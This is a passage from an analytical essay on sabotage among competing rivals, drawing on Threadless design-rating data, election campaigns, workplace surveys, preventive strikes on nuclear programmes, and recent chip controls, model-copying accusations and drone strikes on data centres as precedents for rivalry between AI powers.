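A handicap could therefore make the strongest competitor a more or less attractive target, depending on how strong he was to begin with. Lowering A from 14 points to 8 exposes him to sabotage that would not have been worthwhile before. Lowering him from 10 to 8 makes him a less attractive target and C a more attractive one. It also reduces the most that B can gain from an attack from 0.146 to 0.104, so levelling a contest that is already fairly close could reduce the total amount of sabotage. Brown and Chowdhury's two-competitor model cannot produce that result, because in it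 the gain from sabotage is always largest when the competitors are equal.

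## Contests with many rivals: design competitions, elections and workplaces

Competitors in design competitions, elections and workplaces can usually choose which of several rivals to sabotage, whereas a judo fighter can foul only his opponent and a jockey can hamper only the horses beside him. Design competitions provide the best evidence on that choice because the competition website records every rating entrants give each other. Research on elections offers a clear theory but few counts of real attacks, and research on workplaces relies mostly on employees' reports.

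### Rating rivals on Threadless

Threadless sells T-shirts designed by members of its online community. Riedl, Grad and Lettl analysed 511 of its weekly contests in *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (2019). In these contests, 74,525 people gave about 38 million ratings to 154,086 designs. The researchers changed some of the methods and figures for the version they published in 2024.

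Threadless let anyone enter a shirt design. Members had seven days to rate each entry from zero to five stars, and the company picked three to six winners a week from the designs with the highest averages. Winners received a cash prize and had their names on the shirts. Raters could see the designer's username but not the design's average so far, and nobody outside the company could see who had given which rating. A designer could therefore give a rival zero stars with one click, without risking retaliation.

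A single zero-star rating does little damage. The average design received about 247 ratings, so replacing a three-star rating with a zero lowers its average by about 0.012 stars. For a design that deserved only one star, the drop is about 0.004. A zero lowers a good design's average more than a bad one's, but it changes the result only if two designs are nearly tied.

Since a zero may be honest, Riedl and colleagues compared each designer's ratings in weeks with and without an entry. In simplified notation, they estimated

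Z_ij = β × C_ij + γ × O_ij + a_i + d_j + error

Z_ij is 1 if person i gave design j zero stars and 0 otherwise. C_ij is 1 if i had also entered that week's contest, and O_ij is 1 if the design was i's own. The term a_i captures how harsh i is in general, and d_j captures how many zeros the design attracts from everybody. β measures how competing with rivals changes a person's tendency to give them zero stars, after accounting for the other terms.

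Suppose a designer gives zero stars to 20% of designs in weeks when she has no entry and to 26% in weeks when she has one. If outsiders also gave zero stars to the second group more often, by four percentage points, those designs were probably worse, and only the remaining two points would count as sabotage.

The method relies on people who switch between competing and only rating. The average designer rated in nine contests, entered 1.5 and switched roles 1.4 times, so the estimates depend on many people who each switched once or twice. The method also assumes that people rate honestly when they have no entry. If some of them mark down old rivals even in those weeks, the method will understate sabotage.

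### Strong designers as attackers and targets

Riedl and colleagues found no sabotage on average. Competitors were 0.8 percentage points less likely than outsiders to give a design zero stars, and they rated rivals slightly higher. But about three quarters of entrants rated their own designs, and 97% of those ratings were five stars, while other people's designs averaged 1.8 stars.

This average combines very different results for strong and weak designers. Riedl and colleagues measured designers' skill by the ratings of their earlier work, using each designer's best rating in the 2019 version and average rating in the 2024 version. The table shows how many percentage points each additional star of skill added to the chance of a zero-star rating when the rater was competing.

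| Analysis | Per star of the attacker's skill | Per star of the target's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 version | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2024 version | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2024 version, pairs who had often rated each other | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Riedl and colleagues give coefficients of 0.012 for attackers and 0.002 for targets in the text of the 2019 version. Their table gives 0.008 for attackers and 0.012 for targets, and 0.002 is the coefficient of a different, statistically insignificant term. The table is probably right, since they repeat its figures in the appendix to the 2024 version.

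The published estimates of Riedl and colleagues imply these percentage-point changes in the chance that a designer gives a zero-star rating when competing instead of only rating.

| | Target averages 1 star | Target averages 4 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Rater averages 1 star | −4.0 | +1.7 |
| Rater averages 4 stars | −0.4 | +5.3 |

Weak designers treat other weak designers more kindly when competing with them but mark down strong ones. Strong designers treat weak rivals about the same as in weeks when they aren't competing, but give strong rivals many more zeros. The target's skill matters more than the attacker's. Raising the target from one star to four adds 5.7 points, while raising the attacker by the same amount adds 3.6. Riedl and colleagues put the largest increase, between top designers, at up to 4.5% in 2019 and 6% in 2024.

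Few designers are that good, and the 2024 analysis has only 4,512 observations of raters who averaged at least 3.5 stars and 1,091 of targets at that level, out of 18.8 million ratings. Its figures for top designers are mostly extrapolated from a straight line fitted to people who average between 1.5 and 3 stars. For a rater and target who are both good but not exceptional, at about 2.9 stars each, the increase is 1.8 points.

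The estimates also cannot show whether strong designers single out skilled rivals more than weak designers do, because the equation adds the attacker's effect to the target's and so assumes that strong and weak raters respond equally to a target's skill. A "battle of the giants", as in the laboratory experiment by Harbring and colleagues, would require a larger response from strong raters.

The result about targets is less secure than the result about attackers. To check whether personal rivalries explained the zeros, Riedl and colleagues looked at about 229,000 pairs of people who had rated each other's designs many times, and compared how the same person treated the same rival with and without a prize at stake. Strong designers still gave more zeros when competing. But the increase in zeros for each extra star of a target's skill fell from 1.9 points to 0.2, barely distinguishable from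 no effect. Riedl and colleagues reasonably conclude that old rivalries do not explain the sabotage. The check also suggests that people who know each other's work well may not choose their targets by skill. It relies on far fewer ratings and does not adjust for the quality of each design, so it weakens the main result about targets without overturning it.

Past winners also gave more zeros when competing, by 2.1 points, and received more, by 1.3 points, even after allowing for skill. Raters saw no interim scores, so they could not have targeted the current leader, meaning the designer with the best average that week. They had to judge from the design or the designer's reputation, so this is evidence about favourites.

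### Why strong designers attack more

In the football and judo data, weaker competitors committed more offences. Threadless designers behaved differently, and a simple model used by Riedl and colleagues may explain why. In their example, ten strong and thirty weak designers compete for a $5,000 prize, and a hundred outsiders also rate the designs. On a scale from 0 to 1, an honest rating is 0.8 for a strong design and 0.2 for a weak one. Each designer's chance of winning equals their share of all the rating points.

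If everyone is honest, each strong design collects 112 points (0.8 from each of 140 people) and each weak design 28. The total is 1,960, so a strong designer wins 5.7% of the time and a weak one 1.4%. A zero for a strong rival removes 0.8 points from the total and a zero for a weak rival removes 0.2, so the attacker's share rises more when the rival is strong.

| Value to the attacker of one zero | Strong rival | Weak rival |
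|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker | 11.7 cents | 2.9 cents |
| Weak attacker | 2.9 cents | 0.7 cents |

A strong attacker gains four times as much as a weak one, because removing a rival's points raises every other competitor's chance of winning in proportion to the chance they already had. If each designer would give up five cents to avoid giving an unfair rating, the only sabotage is between strong designers.

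The model is a lottery, like the Bonn experiment with favourites, but it predicts the opposite, that stronger rivals will be the targets, because a zero-star rating damages them more than it damages weak ones.

Weak designers behaved more kindly than the model predicts, and the ratings fit two explanations. In 2019 Riedl and colleagues suggested that weak designers sympathize with others who are also waiting to be judged. In 2024 they proposed that people who rate harmless rivals generously feel entitled to be unfair to dangerous ones.

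They also suggest, following Chen, that good designers are better at recognising good designs, and so know better which ones to mark down. Unlike fouling in football, sabotage on Threadless took no time away from honest work, because designers had finished their own designs before they rated anyone else's. A footballer who concentrates on tackling fairly commits fewer fouls. In horse racing, where the better horses also interfered more, a jockey can obstruct a rival while riding as fast as he can.

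### A larger prize

On 12 July 2005, Threadless doubled the prize for a winning design from $500 to $1,000 without warning, so designers could not hold back their work for the larger prize. Riedl and colleagues compared the six months before the increase with the six months after.

Before the change, competitors were 3.7 percentage points less likely than outsiders to give a rival zero stars. Afterwards they were 1.5 points less likely. Riedl and colleagues count this 2.2-point difference as an increase in sabotage. The increase was 2.3 points in the first three months and 2.0 in the next three, so it did not fade quickly.

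Even with the larger prize, the average competitor was more lenient than the average outsider. The larger prize reduced average leniency, possibly because a few people became much harsher or because most became slightly less generous. The estimate combines designers of every level, so it doesn't show whether the larger prize led people to concentrate on the strongest rivals.

Outsiders' average rating of the designs rose from 1.18 to 1.39 stars after the change, so designers seem to have worked harder as well. Better designs should attract fewer zero-star ratings, so competitors were probably not giving zeros simply because the work was bad.

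In April 2005, eleven weeks before the prize increase, Threadless had also begun dropping designs before their seven days were over if they averaged below 1.5 stars, which made early ratings matter more. Designers responded by rating their own work sooner, after about 25% of a design's ratings had come in instead of 43%. The rule might also have encouraged them to give rivals early zeros. But when Riedl and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false date shortly before the prize increase, competitors appeared to become slightly more lenient, by 0.9 points. The earlier rule is therefore unlikely to have caused the later rise.

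In theory, free-riding should make sabotage rare in contests of this size, which average about 300 designs. In the 2019 version, Riedl and colleagues report more sabotage in larger contests and present this as evidence against Konrad's prediction. Again, though, their figures show only that competitors were less lenient in larger contests. Competitors were 1.2 points less likely than outsiders to give zeros in the smallest contests and 0.4 points less likely in the largest. Free-riding probably matters less on Threadless because an attack takes almost no effort, so competitors save little by leaving it to others.

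### Effects on winners and on later entries

To test whether strategic ratings changed results, Riedl and colleagues removed all ratings by competitors, including self-ratings, and ranked the designs again. The top design changed in 12% of contests, and in 25% of the closest ones. In 2019 they calculated that up to $93,000 of the $775,000 in prizes might have gone to the wrong designers.

But removing any large set of ratings will change some rankings. In the 2024 appendix, Riedl and colleagues instead removed the ratings of an equal number of randomly chosen people, and the winner changed in 10.7% of all contests and 13.8% of close ones. Strategic ratings therefore explain a difference of about 1.3 percentage points overall, or some seven of the 511 contests. By the 2019 method of calculation, that is about $10,000 in misdirected prizes. The difference is larger in close contests, at 11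 points, but only about fifty contests counted as close, so this is roughly six changed winners. Threadless also chose winners from among the best-rated designs, so a different top-ranked design would not always have meant a different winner.

Sabotage may also change who competes. In Münster's model, the strongest competitors may stay away because they expect the most sabotage. On Threadless, designers in the top fifth by skill were about 12% more likely to enter the next contest if they had received one standard deviation more sabotage than average, while those in the bottom fifth were about 16% less likely. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers enjoy fierce competition and take sabotage as recognition. But designers saw only their final average, not the individual ratings, so they could at most suspect sabotage. Strong designers may instead have entered again because their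 scores disappointed them.

Secrecy probably also affects the choice of target. Riedl and colleagues contrast Threadless with Wikipedia, where editors can see who evaluates them. Klapper and colleagues (2024) found that Wikipedia editors directed their negative evaluations at people who were unlikely to retaliate. Wikipedia editors don't compete for a prize, so secrecy may not be the only reason the two sites differ. Still, the contrast fits the idea that people spare strong rivals who can retaliate.

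### Attacks on the front-runner in elections

Politicians attack each other openly, and voters may punish them for it. *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) models elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins a single office. In the model, positive campaigning attracts undecided voters, while negative campaigning makes some of a rival's supporters undecided but also puts off some of the attacker's own.

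A hypothetical example shows how this determines whom a candidate attacks. Suppose that A has 45% of the vote, B has 35%, C has 10% and the rest are undecided. An attack makes a tenth of the target's supporters stay at home, but the attacker loses 4% of his own. Spending the same money on positive advertising wins 2.5 percentage points from undecided voters. A and B care about the gap between them, while C cannot win and so cares only about his own share.

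| Candidate | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on C | Positive campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +1.7 | −1.8 | +2.5 |
| B | +3.1 | – | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.4 | – | +2.5 |

B should attack A, because A has many supporters to lose and B has fewer of his own to put off. A should campaign positively, since attacking B would risk more of his own support and could take less from B. Neither gains from attacking C. If positive advertising were less effective, say because few voters were undecided, A would attack B.

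These choices match the main results of Skaperdas and Grofman. In a two-candidate race, the front-runner campaigns more positively than his opponent. In a three-way race, no candidate attacks the weaker of his two opponents, so any attack is either by or against the front-runner. A candidate who is far behind campaigns only positively.

The result about targets depends on the voting system. If the top two candidates go through to a second round, a candidate in third place needs to overtake the one in second, and attacking the front-runner does him little good. A second prize has the same effect in other contests. The model also assumes that voters are equally easy to turn away from any candidate. If B and C appeal to the same kind of voter, B may do better to attack C and pick up his supporters than to attack A, whose supporters would never vote for B. In a party primary, a weak candidate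 may also hold back because his attacks could damage the party's eventual nominee in the general election.

According to *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective*, Theilmann and Wilhite (1998) gave political consultants hypothetical races that corresponded to the model's predictions and asked them to choose between negative and positive campaigns. As the model predicts, the consultants went negative when behind and positive when ahead. This is good evidence that experienced professionals reason this way, but they risked nothing by attacking in a hypothetical race. Real candidates have uncertain polls, limited money and sometimes personal grudges. The result is also better evidence about who attacks than about which of several rivals they target.

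Researchers would need to interpret counts of real attacks as carefully as the Bonn data. A front-runner who makes few attacks can receive the most even if everyone picks targets at random. In a three-way race, researchers would therefore need to check whether each rival aims more than half of their attacks at the front-runner.

### Harm between colleagues

Office workers can usually choose whom to sabotage, and many compete for promotions. Because they hide most sabotage, the field evidence mostly concerns withheld help or comes from surveys of employees about how their colleagues treat them.

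Jensen, Patel and Raver (2014), in *Is It Better to Be Average?*, studied whether people's performance predicted mistreatment by others in their work group. They found that both high and low performers suffered harm, but colleagues tended to harm high performers covertly and low performers openly.

The harm to high performers fits the prediction that rivals attack the person they need to beat, and covert attacks make sense when that person may have the manager's support. Harm to low performers has several possible explanations. Where the lowest-ranked employee risks dismissal, colleagues gain by keeping him at the bottom. Colleagues may also be punishing someone who leaves them with extra work, which is not sabotage in the economists' sense. Or weak performers may be easy victims, which is possible in Münster's model. A survey of victims cannot easily separate these explanations, since each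 predicts that low performers will report mistreatment.

Surveys miss sabotage that victims don't notice, and skilled saboteurs try to hide it. An employee who never learns that a client left a message can't report that a colleague failed to pass it on. If colleagues harm strong performers mostly in secret but insult weak performers openly, surveys will understate the harm to strong performers more. Surveys can also overstate sabotage, because someone who misses a promotion may blame colleagues who did nothing.

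Sabotage can also lower the performance that researchers use to classify the victim. Suppose that the strongest worker in an office would complete 100 orders a month, that his colleagues average 85, and that they sabotage him because he is ahead, which costs him 20 orders. He completes 80, so a researcher who compares that month's output with his answers will record harm to a below-average worker. Measuring performance before the period that the questions cover would reduce this problem, but not if the sabotage had been going on for years.

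An accurate survey of victims can show that people at a certain level of performance report more harm than others, and whether the pattern is stronger in some groups, but not who the attackers were, how strong they were or whom else they could have harmed. Asking employees anonymously what they have done to each colleague would help, although people probably admit to less than they have done. Comparing offices that reward only the best performer with offices that dismiss the worst would reveal more, because theory predicts that sabotage will target top performers in the first and bottom performers in the second.

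## Rivalry between states: attacks on nuclear programmes and action against AI developers

States competing for a powerful technology can bomb a rival's laboratory, infect its computers or cut off its supply of parts. Most of the known cases of such attacks involve nuclear weapons. Unlike the score in a football match, a government's progress towards a bomb isn't public, so an attacker acts on what it believes about a rival's programme, and it may be wrong.

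### Who attacked whom

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) lists the known instances between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) describes the main cases and adds later ones. The table sorts the cases by which side already had nuclear weapons or was closer to having them. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most analysts believe it built its first around 1967.

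| Position of the attacker | Attacks carried out | Attacks seriously considered |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Israel on Iraq, 1981; US on Iraq, 1991 and 1993; US and Britain on Iraq, 1998; Israel on Syria, 2007 | US on the Soviet Union, 1950s; US on China, early 1960s; Soviet Union on China, 1969; Soviet Union on South Africa, 1970s; India on Pakistan, 1982–87; US on North Korea, 1994 |
| Behind | Iraq on Israel, 1991 | Egypt on Israel, 1967; Libya on Israel, 1981; Pakistan on India, 1984; South Korea on North Korea, 1991 |
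| No clear leader at the time | Allies on German-held Norway, 1942–44; Iran on Iraq, 1980; Iraq on Iran, from 1984 | – |

Laggards account for four of the ten plans but only one of the six attacks between unequal sides, and in that one Iraq's missiles missed the Israeli reactor at Dimona by a wide margin. Several laggards needed help they did not get. Libya, for example, asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to join a raid on Dimona, and neither showed much interest. The numbers are small, but they suggest that lagging states consider attacking the leader but usually lack the means.

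The points example from earlier sections helps to explain why leaders attack at all. With A on 10 points and B and C on 8, A raises his chance of winning from 0.625 to 0.75 by taking 2 points from B. That gain of 0.125 is only slightly smaller than the 0.146 B gains by attacking A. When the gains are this close, the side that can attack more easily will probably do so, and between states that is usually the side with the better air force.

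The choice of targets also depended on more than how advanced a programme was. Fuhrmann notes that the United States would never have bombed British facilities in the early 1950s, although Britain was then one of the states closest to a bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. In their statistical analysis, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a programme if they had already fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic and if their foreign policy interests diverged.

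Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each case. The effect is clearly positive but imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect of autocracy is also hard to separate from that of hostility, because democracies rarely fight each other. Fuhrmann and Kreps suggest on the political science site Good Authority that autocracies worry other states partly because their leaders answer to fewer people at home.

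In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) conclude that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deters states that feel sufficiently threatened. But in Fuhrmann's own case histories, Indian officials gave up a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because they feared condemnation, and American officials thought the military consequences of striking China and North Korea would be too severe. Perhaps governments plan attacks when the threat is large enough, but carry them out only when they find the expected consequences acceptable.

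### Heavy water and a mistaken leader

When the Allies attacked Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, they believed it was a front-runner. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German army controlled a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons enough for a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such a reactor produces plutonium for bombs. Fuhrmann writes that the Allies thought the plant was the programme's main bottleneck.

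British commandos tried to destroy the plant in November 1942 and failed. Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up its heavy-water equipment in February 1943, and that November Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the site, which delayed production by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the remaining heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

Germany was not actually racing. According to the essay *Are you really in a race?*, its leaders had decided in 1942 against anything like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. They decided this before the first commandos set out, so sabotage cannot have been the cause. The Allies' choice of target fits the prediction that rivals attack whoever is ahead only if "ahead" means ahead in the attacker's opinion. The case would count as a leader attacking a laggard if it were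 classified by the actual state of the two programmes.

The same essay describes a similar error in the late 1950s, when American analysts feared that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles faster than the United States. The Soviet leadership had decided against such a build-up in 1958. Most laboratory contests provide little evidence of how often people attack the wrong competitor, because participants knew who the favourite was or saw the scores.

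### Iraq, Syria and Iran

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Saddam Hussein would have built several nuclear bombs and used them to annihilate Israel. Iraq was far from having a bomb, and the reactor was officially civilian and under international inspection, so Israel was acting on what it thought Iraq would do later.

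In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria that North Korea had helped build and that was not yet operating. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but refused because bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause a "severe blowback". Both governments would have benefited from the reactor's destruction, and the one that felt more threatened carried out the attack. Few foreign leaders condemned the raid, so Israel faced little of the blowback that Bush had feared.

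The Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended on one main facility. Israel's two raids are more consistent with the theory that attackers may eliminate a weak rival early in a long contest than with the idea that rivals attack whoever is in front.

Destroying a facility does not always end a programme. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, attacks can push a weapons programme underground and leave other states with a false sense of security. During the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites because the United States did not know they existed.

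Iran was a harder target. Before any open strikes, Fuhrmann named six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy, and judged that an attack was much less likely to succeed than one on a single facility. Some of Iran's opponents first used a computer program, Stuxnet, which security researchers identified in 2010. It made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. Journalists and security researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it.

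Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and a complex at Isfahan. The Israeli government said that Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, though it had a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran's weakness also mattered. Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, wrote before the strikes that many Israelis saw it as a unique chance to destroy Iran's nuclear programme or set it back.

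Stronger states attacked the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Syria and Iran to protect an advantage they already had. Similarly, leading teams in Spanish football received more red cards once a win was worth more points.

These attacks may have had motives other than sabotage. In January 1993 the United States fired missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, although the strikes also set back enrichment. Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry.

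### Why the United States did not attack China

In January 1963 President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser told the director of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. The National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations, and that American officials discussed preventive military action with Taiwan. Fuhrmann adds that the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants.

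Kennedy also told his envoy Averell Harriman to raise the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1963. Historians disagree about whether he was proposing a joint attack or had nothing specific in mind. The Soviet Union did not take up the idea.

Meanwhile, a State Department study had argued that the United States would keep a huge military advantage even if China acquired intercontinental missiles, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). The study predicted that China would go on probing its neighbours' borders and supporting revolutionary movements much as before, so American policy needed no change. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, judged that the study had an immediate impact, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably. China tested its first bomb in October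 1964.

The title of The Diplomat's article claims too much, since Kennedy's successor could have rejected an attack for other reasons, including the military burden. But the study's reasoning matches the theory well. In the points example, a leader on 14 points gains nothing by attacking rivals on 8. Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would narrow the American lead, while the study concluded that the lead would stay too large for the bomb to matter. The two sides of the American debate disagreed about the size of the lead, and in the theory only a small lead is worth protecting by force.

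### Chip controls and copied models

The United States also leads China in AI, and it has tried to keep that lead by restricting what China can buy. In October 2022 it barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it applied the rules to many chips that foreign firms make with American technology. The government said it wanted to stop China from using the chips to modernise its armed forces. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

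These controls meet the economists' definition of sabotage in most respects, because they are deliberate, cost American companies sales, and make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. But refusing to sell something does not destroy anything, and nobody had promised China the chips. The closest parallel is a worker who withholds help from a competing colleague, although the United States also pressed the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking equipment.

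The controls have also changed with American commercial interests. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but not state-of-the-art chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Friendly relations with the United States also matter. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, the United Arab Emirates obtained the same access to advanced chips as European countries after years of lobbying. The Emirates are further behind in AI than China is, but they are an American partner.

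China has shown that a competitor that is behind can do the same when it controls something the leader needs. In October 2025 it announced tighter export controls on rare earths, metals needed to make chips and many other products. Exports for making advanced chips would be reviewed case by case. China suspended the new rules a month later as part of a trade truce. It had said they were for national security, and they also gave it bargaining power, so slowing American AI may not have been the aim.

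American companies more often accuse Chinese competitors of copying than of sabotage. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusers had the account records, but they were commercial rivals of the companies they accused and had an interest in tighter controls. Even if the accusations are all true, the copying did not damage the original models.

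Theft is therefore closer to cheating than to sabotage, and it changes the incentives of those who are behind. If B copies enough from A to go from 8 points to 10, his chance of winning rises from 0.1875 to 0.4375 and C's falls to 0.125. If he instead destroys 2 of A's points, his chance rises only to 0.333, and C gains as much as he does. B keeps all the benefit of copying, so he has no reason to wait for someone else to act. A competitor who relies on copying also needs the leader to keep producing something worth copying.

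Where copying a leader's work is as easy as damaging it, laggards should therefore prefer to copy. But copying only lets a company catch up, and it needs some advance of its own to move ahead. A government might still choose sabotage if it feared what the leader would do after finishing first.

### Strikes on data centres

The physical attacks on computing facilities in 2026 happened during wars. The day after the United States and Israel began an offensive against Iran in late February, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The News' *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the centres supported enemy intelligence activities. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reports that nearly 60 AWS services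 went down.

Iran is far behind the United States in AI, but the strikes are weak evidence that laggards attack leaders. Iran gave a military reason for the attack, and AWS runs ordinary cloud services, including banking apps. Iran's choice of target also reflects what it could reach. Gulf data centres lie within about 200 miles of its territory, and Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates during the war, far more than at Israel.

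Six months after the attacks, an AWS site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to the Hindustan Times article. Mint's *Decoded* reports that in September AWS could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the affected facilities. The attacks may also discourage investment. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi and planned to take a fifth of its capacity, but by September it had not signed a lease, for reasons that are not public.

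In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, according to reports cited by Mint, which describes the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. The sites held three supercomputers with American A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace because of export restrictions. The site at Kaluga was Yandex's largest, with a capacity of 63 megawatts, though *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* (Tom's Hardware) notes that nobody had confirmed it was the intended target. Ukraine later hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

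Neither Russia nor Ukraine leads the world in AI. The Yandex sites ran email, payments and navigation as well as supercomputers, so Ukraine would have had good reasons to hit them even if they had held no AI chips. Damage to Russian AI may have been a welcome side effect, but its extent is uncertain. No government has claimed an attack on an AI developer intended to slow its research. These cases therefore provide no clear precedent for the proposal discussed in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that rivals will sabotage any project close to building AI far more capable than people.

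### War games about an AI race

Researchers have used role-playing games to explore situations that have not happened yet. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, teams represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes sessions of four to five hours, usually with four teams, in which governments that fall behind sometimes take military action against the leader. In most of the nuclear cases, by contrast, the attacker was not behind.

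The game's designers based their published analysis on the experience of facilitators of 43 games over four years. Facilitators remember a dramatic attack better than an uneventful session, and "sometimes" gives no rate. A typical game has only two governments, so it cannot show that governments prefer leaders as targets. The designers intend the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so it probably attracts people who already think that losing the race could be disastrous.

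The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has a larger programme. Girven reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours in two-hour sessions, or roughly 13 people a run. The players were volunteers chosen for their expertise, so they resemble the officials who would make such decisions more than students do, but they aren't a random sample of those officials.

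*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players advised the American president. They first learned that China had started a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have crossed the threshold for AGI and wanted government support. Players who saw falling behind China as the main threat tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those more worried about dangers to humanity leaned towards an agreement with China, even if it meant giving up some of the American advantage. Those who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

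As in the debate about China's bomb, the players' beliefs about the value of the prize and the size of the gap influenced what they wanted to do. But everyone played the American side, and RAND's staff decided what China did. Players also took American roles in Robot Insurgency, another RAND scenario, which was run four times. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on that scenario, describes them acting as members of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions. Such games can show when Americans would favour hindering a rival, but not which side would attack first.

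Two further RAND studies are theoretical. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, describes the conditions under which a state might go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, infers from RAND's work in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so informing them about it could increase the danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race mathematically and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, the outcome the players' incentives lead to. That conclusion depends on the payoffs he assigned to each outcome, and the nuclear record contains many pairs of hostile states that never attacked each other's programmes.

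Players in a game risk nothing by ordering an air strike. Sessions that end after a few hours also leave little time for retaliation, which may make attacks look less risky than they are. As in laboratory experiments, listing attack as an option may also encourage players to try it.

### Operations that nobody knows about

Researchers can only study attacks that somebody has discovered or admitted. A reactor explosion is obvious, but a centrifuge broken by malware looks much like one broken by a bad bearing. Stuxnet became public only because it spread to computers outside Natanz. If it had stayed inside the plant, Iran's losses might still look like poor engineering.

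Differences in how often attacks become known can skew comparisons between leaders and laggards. Suppose each group carried out ten attacks. If leaders mostly used aircraft and eight of their attacks became known, while laggards mostly used covert methods and only four of theirs did, leaders would account for two thirds of the known attacks even though both groups had attacked equally often. The real proportions are unknown. Powerful states also have the best covert tools, as Stuxnet suggests, so the bias could run the other way.

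Failed and abandoned plans are even easier to miss. The public learned the details of Kennedy's deliberations about China almost forty years later, from declassified American documents. North Korea and China have released little comparable material, so a list of attacks that states "seriously considered" will overrepresent governments with open archives. It will also lack recent plans, including any against AI developers.

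States that might be attacked also change their behaviour. *Seeking the Bomb*, a study of how states pursue nuclear weapons, argues that fear of preventive attack shapes their strategies. Some seek protection from a great power, some hide their programmes, and others may never start one. The programmes that would have attracted the most attacks may therefore be protected, secret or never started, much as the strongest competitors may be missing from the contest in Münster's model.

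An AI developer whose training data has been sabotaged may be unable to tell the sabotage from an ordinary error, or may keep it quiet to reassure customers. A developer that accuses a foreign rival of copying its model may hope for government protection. Public accusations about AI are therefore likely to involve copying more often than sabotage, even if states have attempted both.

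## How far the findings carry over to AI powers

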